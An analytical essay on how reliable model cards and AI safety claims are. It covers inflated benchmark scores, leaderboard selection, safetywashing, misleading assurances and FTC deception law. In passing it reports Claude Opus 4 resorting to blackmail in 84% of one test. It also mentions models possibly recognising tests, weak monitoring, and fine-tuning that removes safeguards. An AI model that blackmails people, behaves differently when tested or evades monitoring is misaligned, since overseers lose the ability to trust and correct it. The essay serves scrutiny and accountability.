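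Developers may also fear that disclosure would help people misuse a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that transparency can reveal vulnerabilities, but argues that experience in computer security counts strongly against relying on secrecy for protection. The fear is most reasonable for details such as the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to make a weapon. It applies little to most of what deployers need to know. For example, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with Scottish speakers.

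Developers can also hide bad results more easily when other developers have no results to report. Suppose that half of the developers in the economists' example have never tested their models, and that readers know this. Readers then can't assume that a silent developer is hiding a bad score, because it may never have run the test. Even if every reader reasons perfectly and proof costs nothing, a developer that has run the test is better off staying silent if its model scored below 41. Jin and colleagues also mention the possibility, raised in the economic literature, that sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. A developer that never tests for bias, for example, can truthfully tell customers that it has no results to publish.

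## How accurate are the performance figures in model cards?

Test scores are probably the part of a model card most likely to attract users, and they are specific enough for other people to check. People who have checked them often got lower scores than the card led them to expect. A score can drop for several ordinary reasons when someone else runs the test, so most of this evidence doesn't show that authors lied.

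Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 practitioners who use Hugging Face. Nine named differences between claimed and actual performance as an obstacle to reusing models, and ten named missing details. One said that "some of the models are over-promising". Two had followed an author's steps exactly, including the hardware settings, and still couldn't reproduce the claimed results. Another had found broken scripts and wrongly named models, so carelessness probably caused some of the problems.

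These engineers usually downloaded a few candidate models, fine-tuned them and compared the results themselves. A deployer without test data has to rely on the card. We can't determine from twelve interviews how often a card's figures are wrong, but a later team tried to measure it.

### A test of 500 sentiment models

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the cards of sentiment analysis models, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. It covered the 500 most downloaded of the 1,207 such models on Hugging Face in August 2024. Four annotators read every card and rated each of 39 elements from Hugging Face's template, such as the training data and the out-of-scope uses, as fully, partly or not covered. The majority rating was final.

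Of the 500 cards, 96% had no information on bias, risks and limitations, 99% had none on out-of-scope uses, and 68% had none on the training data. For 23% of the models, the outputs had labels such as "Label0", and the annotators couldn't work out which sentiment each label stood for.

However, most of these models had hardly any users. The top 100 accounted for over 99.99% of downloads across all 1,207. Names further down the list include "testing", "HF_tutor" and "my_model", which suggests that some authors were only practising.

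The team then ran the models on three public datasets: about 60,000 tweets, 126,000 Amazon reviews and 4,846 sentences about finance. They measured performance with macro F1, which is the average of a model's F1 scores over all the labels. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are right with the share of real cases that it finds. A perfect model gets 1. About 88% of the models they could compare did worse than their cards reported, and the paper concludes that about 88% of authors "overstate their models' performance".

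### What the 88% figure measures

The finding that 88% of models scored lower than their cards reported is based on far fewer than 500 models. About 60% of the cards gave no score, roughly another 10% gave no macro F1 score, and about 4% of the models produced errors during testing. If all three percentages refer to the full 500, about 130 models remain, of which about 114 scored lower.

A bigger problem is that the reported and measured scores mostly came from different test data. Almost none of the cards specified the test data, so Kadasi and colleagues substituted three datasets of their own. Models usually do best on texts like those they were trained on, so most would score lower on somebody else's data even if every author had reported an honest result.

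Some of the mismatches between models and test data were extreme. At least 25 of the 100 most downloaded models have another language or country in their names, such as Arabic, Japanese or Swedish, but the tweets and financial sentences are in English. A Japanese model that really scores 0.90 on Japanese reviews may do little better than guessing on English tweets, and its author would then count as having overstated its performance. Other models would have scored too high, because the team tested on whole datasets, including the parts meant for training. About 55 of the 500 models had trained on one of the three datasets and had already seen many of the answers.

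The paper shows the size of the gaps only in a chart, but it gives averages for a further test on 1,000 Reddit comments from forums about ten Asian countries. The average score was 0.74 in the cards and 0.41 on the comments. This is a very large drop, since random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 0.33. But the comments were mostly about politics and often sarcastic, and the four people who labelled them frequently disagreed (their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so no model could have come close to 1. The two averages may also cover different sets of models, since most cards had no score to include.

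I would be wrong to read the study as showing that nearly nine in ten authors exaggerate.

The results support the claim that the score on a model card poorly predicts how the model will do on other texts, which is useful for a deployer to know. To show that the scores are exaggerated, someone would still have to rerun each model on the data its author used. That should be feasible for many of the roughly 55 models trained on these well-known datasets.

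The completeness of a model card is a weak predictor of the model's performance. Completeness had a correlation of at most 0.23 with measured performance, compared with 0.62 with download rank, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

### How an honest score can be too high

One unintentional cause of inflated figures is overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples. A model trained on tweets to one airline during a month of strikes at one airport may learn that the airport's name signals a complaint. That association works well on test tweets from the same month but fails on tweets from other months. The problem is worse if the test items also appear in the training data, an overlap that large companies rarely disclose.

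Choosing the best run can also inflate the reported score. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so developers often train several versions and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose five versions are equally good, and each would label 80% of all possible texts correctly. On the same 500 test texts, they score 78.4%, 79.0%, 79.6%, 80.8% and 82.2%, an average of 80%. The developer releases the last version and reports 82.2% on its card. Anyone who repeats the test on those 500 texts will get the same figure, but the model will label only about 80% of new texts correctly.

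If a model's true accuracy is 80% and it is tested on 500 texts, chance typically moves its score by √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The best of five independent scores overstates the true accuracy by 1.16 times that amount on average, or 2.1 points. The table gives the average printed score for other cases.

| Equally good versions tested | Printed score with 500 test texts | Printed score with 5,000 test texts |
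|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 81.1% |

These figures assume that the versions make their mistakes independently. Related versions tend to fail on the same texts, which makes the excess smaller. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, for instance, it shrinks by about 30%. Versions may also differ in quality, in which case part of the gain is real because choosing the highest score finds a better model.

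The remedy is to test the chosen version again on data that wasn't used to choose it, and to publish that result. A developer that can't do this can at least state how many versions it tried. Reports rarely include such information. Türkoğlu's *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found only four that mentioned more than one training run or reported how much results varied between runs. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards did. (Language models classified the reports, and no person has checked the classifications.) Training a large model twice may cost too much, but a developer can still state that a result comes from a single run.

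### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about choosing the best version concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, and a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers work for Cohere, a competitor whose models appear on the leaderboard.

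To see how much a company could gain by testing several versions of a model, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers' simulation is less convincing, because the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

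LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers chose the amount of variation in their simulation arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win roughly 51.6% of contests against an equally strong model. It also argued that the identical copies differed only by statistical noise, because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but choosing the best score exploits this noise. With margins of about 21 points either way, a company that published the higher of two identical models' scores would gain about 6 points on average.

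LMArena's stronger argument is that a lucky score drifts back towards the true one after release, because new visitors keep voting. LMArena also planned to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. But authors rarely revise model cards, as Schölzel found, so a lucky launch-day score can stay in one for years.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply didn't address cherry-picking. He argued that letting companies hide their other scores encourages them to game the system and deprives everyone else of useful information. LMArena's longer response defends private testing as a way for companies to find their best models. Both arguments can be right, since private testing can help a company improve a model and also make the model look better than it is.

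The effect of selection also depends on how similar the versions are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions call for as much statistical caution as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbours on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three pairs differed by enough to count as statistical evidence that the higher-ranked model was better, even with no allowance for hidden testing. A deployer therefore learns almost nothing from a model card's claim that its model narrowly beat the next one in a ranking.

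Meta may have done more than choose one lucky version. The 2026 paper *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, each number in the table could be accurate for some model even if no single model achieved them all.

### Choosing benchmarks and rivals

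Most language model releases compare the new model with its competitors, and these comparisons can mislead even when each score is accurate. Of the 40 reports that Türkoğlu examined, 22 copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other documents, and only eight reran the rival models under one setup. The setup can change a score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. A developer that copied the lower score could claim to beat LLaMA by a wide margin with a model that was no better.

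Retesting competing models solves only part of this problem. As *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, the developer still picks which competitors to include, tests them itself and decides which benchmarks to report. Two equally good models will each score higher on about half of a set of benchmarks by chance, so both developers could publish accurate tables in which their own model comes first.

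Developers leave out most benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. The scores cover 10.3% of the possible configuration-benchmark pairs, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. Nobody knows what the missing scores would be, and many gaps must be innocent, because no developer has reason to run every test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. The best models now score above 90 on that exam, so it barely distinguishes between them.

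The choice of benchmarks can still leave a deployer without the figure it needs. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) examined the scores that four Chinese developers reported for recent models. The main results tables contained 20 of 28 possible scores on seven benchmarks for coding and carrying out tasks, but none on seven benchmarks that test whether a model can use information wherever it appears in a long text. A law firm that wants a model to find one clause in a 200-page contract would care most about the long-text scores. The developers may have reported what most customers ask for, and the missing scores might have been good.

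### What this means for promotion and safety claims

Choosing the best result gives a model card a promotional slant even if every number is correct, but none of these studies shows that the practice has become more common in model cards. Kadasi and colleagues examined cards at only one point in time. Türkoğlu compared years on a related question and found no clear trend in how often reports properly tested the design features they presented as new.

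Inflated accuracy scores don't show that a card's safety statements are false, and nearly all of the sentiment models' cards had no safety statements. But choosing the best of several versions can make safety results look better too. If five versions each have a 20% chance of answering a prompt harmfully, and each is tested on 500 prompts, the lowest measured rate will be about 18% on average. Tests of dangerous abilities have a further weakness. A low score is reassuring, so a developer that makes little effort to draw out its model's abilities will get a better-looking result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that companies' reports on chemical and biological risks often give only basic information about how the testers prompted the model. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability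 or that the testers didn't try hard enough to find it.

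## Does promotional safety language mislead deployers?

Promotional safety language can mislead deployers even if it is entirely true. It is hard to say how often this happens, because researchers have studied what developers write about safety much more closely than what deployers do after reading it.

### Five kinds of safety statement

The safety statements in model cards and launch announcements fall into roughly five kinds:

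- A general disclaimer warns of a problem without describing it. Chae and colleagues give the example "may generate harmful content".
- An assurance praises the model or its developer. Google's card for its Gemma models calls them "designed from the ground up for Responsible AI development".
- An account of process describes what the developer did. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI explained that reviewers and automated filters look for misuse.
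- A test result reports how the model behaved when somebody tried it. Anthropic's figure of 84% for blackmail by Claude Opus 4 is one.
- A comparison ranks the model against its rivals. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 called it, "we suspect, the best-aligned frontier model by any developer".

A developer can write a disclaimer or an assurance without testing anything. A description of process is better because it makes a factual claim, such as that the developer employs reviewers. But it describes the developer's effort, not its results, and the filters might catch nearly all misuse or very little of it. The wording "we suspect" in the comparison for Claude Opus 4.5 is honest about the uncertainty, but it also makes the claim almost impossible to disprove.

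Developers often relied on broad disclaimers in the safety sections of the popular hub cards that Chae and colleagues examined. These developers did not say how they had tested the model, what had gone wrong, or when its safeguards failed, such as when a user asks for something dangerous in a role-play or works up to it over several messages. Chae and colleagues give no count for this finding, so it is best taken as their judgement after looking at many cards.

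A model card would be much more useful to a company building a homework helper for children if it reported that the model gave dangerous instructions in 14 of 200 conversations in which the tester claimed to be writing a story. The company could then block such requests, test them itself or choose another model.

### Four ways to mislead

A developer might test whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests and find that it refuses 98% of them in English but only 71% in Polish. The developer could mislead a Polish deployer by falsely printing 98% for both languages, by selectively printing only the English figure, or by vaguely claiming "strong multilingual safeguards" without giving a number. Another developer could fine-tune the chatbot for customer service and copy the 98% to the new model's card, even though nobody has tested the new model.

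A hobbyist who copies the parent model's safety section may honestly believe that it still applies. But fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of GPT-3.5's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though by less. Chae and colleagues describe a related problem they call hidden heritage. Developers often train models on text or feedback from other models and rarely document this in a standard way, so a deployer can't tell where a model's refusal behavior came from.

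### How much an assurance should change a reader's mind

A statement is informative to the extent that developers of good models are more likely to make it than developers of bad ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 700 of 1,000 models are adequate for a deployer's purpose. Before reading anything about the models, the deployer should give each one a 70% chance of being adequate. An assurance such as "built responsibly" comes with 95% of the adequate models and 90% of the inadequate ones. A good result on a relevant safety test appears in the cards of 80% of the adequate models and 20% of the inadequate ones.

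| What the card contains | Adequate models | Inadequate models | Chance that the model is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assurance | 665 | 270 | 71% |
| No assurance | 35 | 30 | 54% |
| A good test result | 560 | 60 | 90% |
| No good test result | 140 | 240 | 37% |

The assurance raises the estimate by one percentage point, while the test result raises it by 20. If the deployer wants to be at least 80% sure before adopting a model, the assurance should never change its decision.

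Several assurances in one card are weaker evidence than they seem. Ten independent statements of this kind would raise the estimate to 80%, but the statements in a card are not independent. The same communications team probably wrote them all, and a team willing to write one would also be willing to write the others.

An assurance that carries so little information does harm only if readers overrate it. Suppose a deployer thinks only half of the developers of inadequate models would call them responsible. It will estimate that a model with an assurance has an 82% chance of being adequate, when the true figure is 71%. If it adopts 100 such models, it will expect 18 inadequate ones and get 29. This calculation doesn't show whether real deployers make this mistake.

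Fine-tuning also makes a real test result less reliable. If it makes a quarter of adequate models inadequate and fixes none of the others, the 90% chance that the parent model is adequate falls to 68% for the fine-tuned version. A deployer who still relied on the parent's result would be more than 20 percentage points too confident.

### Safety scores that track general ability

Even a test result can mislead if the test doesn't measure what its name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety or just capability. If a benchmark mostly measures capability, a developer can train a larger model, get a higher score and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

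They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the benchmarks on a common scale.
2. They combined these scores into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. This single score captured about 71% of the variation.
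3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100% and exactly reversed ones −100%.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
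|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Quality of answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Bias when the text settles the answer (BBQ) | 77% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Bias when the text leaves the answer open (BBQ) | −37% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

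About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The two results for BBQ, a test of social bias, show how much it can matter which one a developer reports. In one version of its questions, a text might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them struggled with a phone, without saying who did. The unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. In the other version, the text states who struggled, so a model can answer by reading carefully. BBQ includes this version as a check on the first, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind and other prominent developers still often report scores on it as a measure of safety.

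The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Developers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and its confidence is always 60%, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time but its confidence is always 100%, so it is overconfident. Its Brier score is still better, at 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10, because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between the Brier score and accuracy on one set of questions, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

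One objection to the paper's argument is that the share of "around half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The list includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose designers hoped it would help researchers study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Most developers report it as a test of scientific knowledge, so its correlation with capability is expected. Another objection is that the companies that spend most on training may also spend most on safety, which would produce a correlation between capability and safety scores even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly.

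For deployers, the main objection is that a safety property can be useful whatever caused it. A health website is better off with a model that repeats fewer medical myths, even if the improvement came entirely from more training. Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with what researchers should work on, and they argued for problems that making models more capable won't solve. A deployer is misled only if it takes a high truthfulness score as a sign that the model is safe in other ways. That would be a serious mistake, because the more capable models in the study showed more knowledge of weapons and were more likely to flatter users. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

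*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might deserve a worse safety rating than the much older GPT-2, which could not design a weapon. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), concludes that capability and safety seem to improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced vulnerability more than expected from general progress.

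Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another. They ran three of them on the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025, and each had a different winner:

- OpenAI's o3-mini was best at recognising harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless (97%).
- OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano was best at resisting instructions hidden in the text it was reading (94%).
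- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed the least of the harmful tasks it was given, for a safety score of 0.89 out of 1.

A developer could therefore truthfully advertise any of these three as the safest model tested. But Llama 3.1 8B resisted only 32% of the hidden instructions and recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. It may also have won partly because it is less capable. The score measures only how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses.

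They also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 on the first benchmark's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The link with capability depended on the measure. On that benchmark, the correlation with a test of general knowledge was 71% for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 16% for recognising safe ones. Two of the benchmarks had a strong negative relationship across the first seven models, but it vanished when the team had tested 18. Ren and colleagues' results therefore also call for some caution, although they tested more models.

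### A sound conclusion with an inadequate case

A long and specific safety document can still fail to support its conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is far more specific than the assurances above. It addresses the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, in eight numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

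In October, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

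The reason the July models were low-risk matters because models keep getting more capable. Good safeguards might also protect users of the next model, but if the July models were safe because they were weak, the conclusion doesn't apply to a stronger one. Anyone who repeats "Anthropic's models are low-risk" a year later would then be applying it to a model it never covered.

The three reviewers had read an internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so by their account someone who read only the public version would have overestimated it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, such as keeping attackers from learning where its monitoring is weak, but readers would still have been left with too favourable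 an impression.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A company with a veto is more likely to block criticism than praise, so the review's criticism is probably more reliable than its endorsement.

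METR has reached similar verdicts on another part of Anthropic's reporting, on AI that speeds up AI research. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

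This kind of verdict is also easy to quote selectively. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter (Mowshowitz, 2026), covered the October review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A salesperson could accurately quote "Affirms Risk is Low" and leave out the questions about methodology.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suggests that the problem goes beyond one company. She argues that AI companies generally don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. If she is right, some developers write vaguely because nobody yet knows how to measure what they are describing. They can still admit this, as Anthropic partly did in its list of limitations.

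Few deployers will read such a report, but the case is useful because outsiders rarely compare a company's public safety argument with a fuller private version.

### Do deployers read safety statements and act on them?

A card's wording can mislead a deployer only if someone there reads it, relies on it, and chooses differently because of it. The evidence is weaker for each successive step.

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, then 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no degree-level training in the field. The analysts thought aloud as they read the Hugging Face card for a popular model that labels sentences as positive or negative. The researchers also showed them an interactive card they had designed, which let users try out sentences and see results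 for different groups.

Almost half of the analysts could not explain what the model did after reading the standard card. Four took it for a general text classifier, two thought the model and its base model did the same job, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were guessing. The card was unusually confusing because readers had to combine the pages of a base model and a model fine-tuned from it, but many models on the hub are fine-tuned from other models. Readers who don't understand what a model does can't judge whether its safety section leaves anything out.

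The study can't show how many people read cards without a researcher asking them to. One analyst said they would lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds if they had to work to find what they wanted. An expert said some people consult documentation only when they run into a problem. People who don't read a card can't be misled by its safety statements, but they also miss its warnings.

The analysts differed in how much they would rely on what they read. One said that the card "would not be my only data point", because relying on it alone would quickly get an analyst fired. Another grew suspicious when a developer reported a single metric, since the developer might have picked one that looked good. But a third said that seeing results for legally protected groups on the interactive card "made me think that things are headed in the right direction". This suggests that a heading about fairness can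 reassure people before they look at the numbers under it. Two analysts worried that too much guidance on ethics and safety could create a false sense of security.

Some readers ignored safety statements or misunderstood them. One expert called the usual remarks on bias a "cop-out" because they don't specify what the bias is or where it occurs. Another expert asked what the original card meant by calling the training data "fairly neutral". One analyst took "bias" in its statistical sense and did not connect it with discrimination, so even an honest warning about bias would have failed to inform this reader.

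Research on labels provides some evidence that reassurance can affect people's intentions. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 members of the public and found that a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased their trust in it and their willingness to use it. The effect was larger when more was at stake, for example in medicine. But the respondents were not choosing a model for a company, and they reported only intentions. The label also stood for an outside audit, which should persuade people more than a developer's praise for its own model.

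None of these studies varied the safety wording of a model card and recorded which model people then deployed. The download experiment described earlier came closest to measuring real choices, but it compared full cards with almost empty ones. In 2026, Chae and colleagues still listed controlled experiments on downstream developers' behaviour as future work. Such an experiment could give engineers a choice of two models for a realistic task and change only the safety section of one card, so that some saw a vague assurance, some a frank list of failures and some nothing. If the assurance made engineers more likely to choose that model without testing it, that would be fairly direct evidence of harm.

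Until someone runs such an experiment, it is reasonable to believe promotional safety language misleads some deployers, particularly those without specialist staff. The evidence does not show that it misleads most of them.

### Deployers who run their own tests

Professional deployers may not need to trust a model card. The engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed usually tried several models before choosing one. Critics of disclosure rules point out that privacy notices and nutrition labels often fail to inform the public, but Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model cards are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers. This is probably true of a bank with its own machine learning team, but it is less true of the analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study, who worked in finance, insurance and education. That study, however, deliberately excluded people with formal training.

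Deployers can catch common problems by testing, even if the model card is misleading. A deployer that tries 200 typical questions will soon notice if the model gets a third of them wrong. But safety failures are often rare, and detecting them takes much larger tests. If a model gives no harmful answer in *n* independent trials, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be 1%. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, the deployer would need about 3,000 clean trials, with every answer checked. At a rate of one in 1,000, a service that handles 100,000 conversations a month would produce about 100 harmful answers a month. Few small companies will run such a large test, so they have to rely on the developer for information about rare failures.

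Deployers also test models only after making a shortlist. One of the analysts described opening six or seven model cards to decide which models were worth trying. If one developer lists its model's failures and another writes only that its model is responsible, the deployer may reject the first model without testing it. Tests will reveal faults in the models the deployer tries, but they won't show that it rejected a better model because its card was honest.

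Deployers can't test some safety claims, such as those about how well the developer monitors misuse. A large enough customer can ask for evidence in its contract. Other deployers have to trust the developer or look for an outside review.

### When is a safety claim legally deceptive?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) sets out three conditions for deception:

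1. There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was actually deceived. The lack of an experiment on deployers is therefore less of an obstacle to a legal case than to a scientific conclusion. However, the second condition can help a developer, because engineers may be expected to read a technical claim more critically than the public would.

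The law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it, but usually allows obvious exaggeration and mere opinion, on the theory that sensible people don't rely on them. This gives developers another reason to prefer a phrase like "built responsibly" to a specific figure. But vagueness is not always a defence. In its guidance on environmental marketing, the FTC warns companies against unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly", because consumers may read specific and far-reaching benefits into them. One could make the same argument about "responsible AI".

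The FTC has already applied these rules to AI products. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it had scored 53% in tests on general writing. According to the FTC, the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing, so the accuracy claim also covered material it could not handle. Both companies settled. Neither case involved a model card, but the FTC could raise the same objections to a card that made such claims to attract customers.

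In 2026 the FTC turned to the largest developers. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had demanded records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies from both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

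These inquiries show that the FTC believes its existing powers cover how AI companies handle safety, apart from newer state laws that directly ban misleading safety statements. An agency can subpoena evidence and then find nothing wrong, so the inquiries don't establish that either company deceived anyone. It is also unclear whether the investigation concerns what the companies wrote in their system cards. The FTC can act against practices that are unfair but not deceptive, so it could bring a case over a safety incident without deciding whether a published safety claim was misleading.

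## Which fields and formats would make a card more informative?

A developer who writes "extensively tested for safety" gives the reader nothing to check. The claim becomes useful when the developer also has to describe the test and report the model's results. Researchers have designed many forms that ask for these details. Most aim to fix test results that nobody can repeat, models of unknown origin, or cards organised too differently to compare. Small studies suggest that a form can change what people write and notice, but none shows that it leads them to a better model.

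### Turning a safety claim into fields

Suppose a small company has fine-tuned a chatbot and tested it on 400 requests for dangerous instructions. The table replaces the company's claim of extensive testing with separate fields. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | HelpChat 2.1, released 3 March 2026 |
| Test and version | 400 requests for dangerous instructions, version 1.2, free to download |
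| Conditions | English only, one message per conversation, default settings |
| Tester | The developer; two employees read every answer |
| Date of test | 20 February 2026 |
| Result | 12 harmful answers in 400 (3%, 95% interval 1.7–5.2%) |
| Known failures | 9 of the 12 came from the 100 requests presented as fiction |
| Fine-tuned versions | Not tested |

The entry on known failures is probably the most useful. The model failed on 9% of the requests presented as fiction and on 1% of the others, so a company building a storytelling app would want its own filter, while a bank's help desk might not need one. A deployer in Poland can see from the test conditions that the result doesn't cover Polish.

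Readers also need the number of requests to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion. A rival's card might say only "no harmful answers found", without mentioning that the test used just 40 requests. After so few trials, the rival's true failure rate could still be about 7%, which is above the top of HelpChat's interval, even though zero failures sounds better than HelpChat's 12. If another rival reports 20 failures in a similar test of 400 requests, its 5% rate is two percentage points higher than HelpChat's, but that gap could easily be luck.

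The 3% failure rate applies to requests for dangerous instructions, which most users never make, so the rate in ordinary use is lower. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, a service with 100,000 conversations a month will receive about 100 of these requests and give about three harmful answers.

The company could still have picked an easy test or miscounted. But anyone can now download the 400 requests and repeat the test, which nobody could do from the original sentence alone.

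### Test results that others can repeat

Several proposals apply this approach to all of a model's test results. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on how developers report tests and designed a short form with these fields:

- the types of input and output tested, such as text or images;
- the number and names of the languages tested;
- for each ability, the benchmark, the metric and the score, with separate columns for prompts that contain no worked examples and for other ways of prompting;
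- the same details for each safety test;
- for each outside risk assessment, who carried it out, which risk it covered, the result and a link;
- footnotes from the developer.

They then tried to fill in the form for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the only safety result was 80.6, an average over six datasets. A model that scored 95 on five of them and 8.6 on the sixth would have the same average, so a reader who saw only the average could miss a serious weakness.

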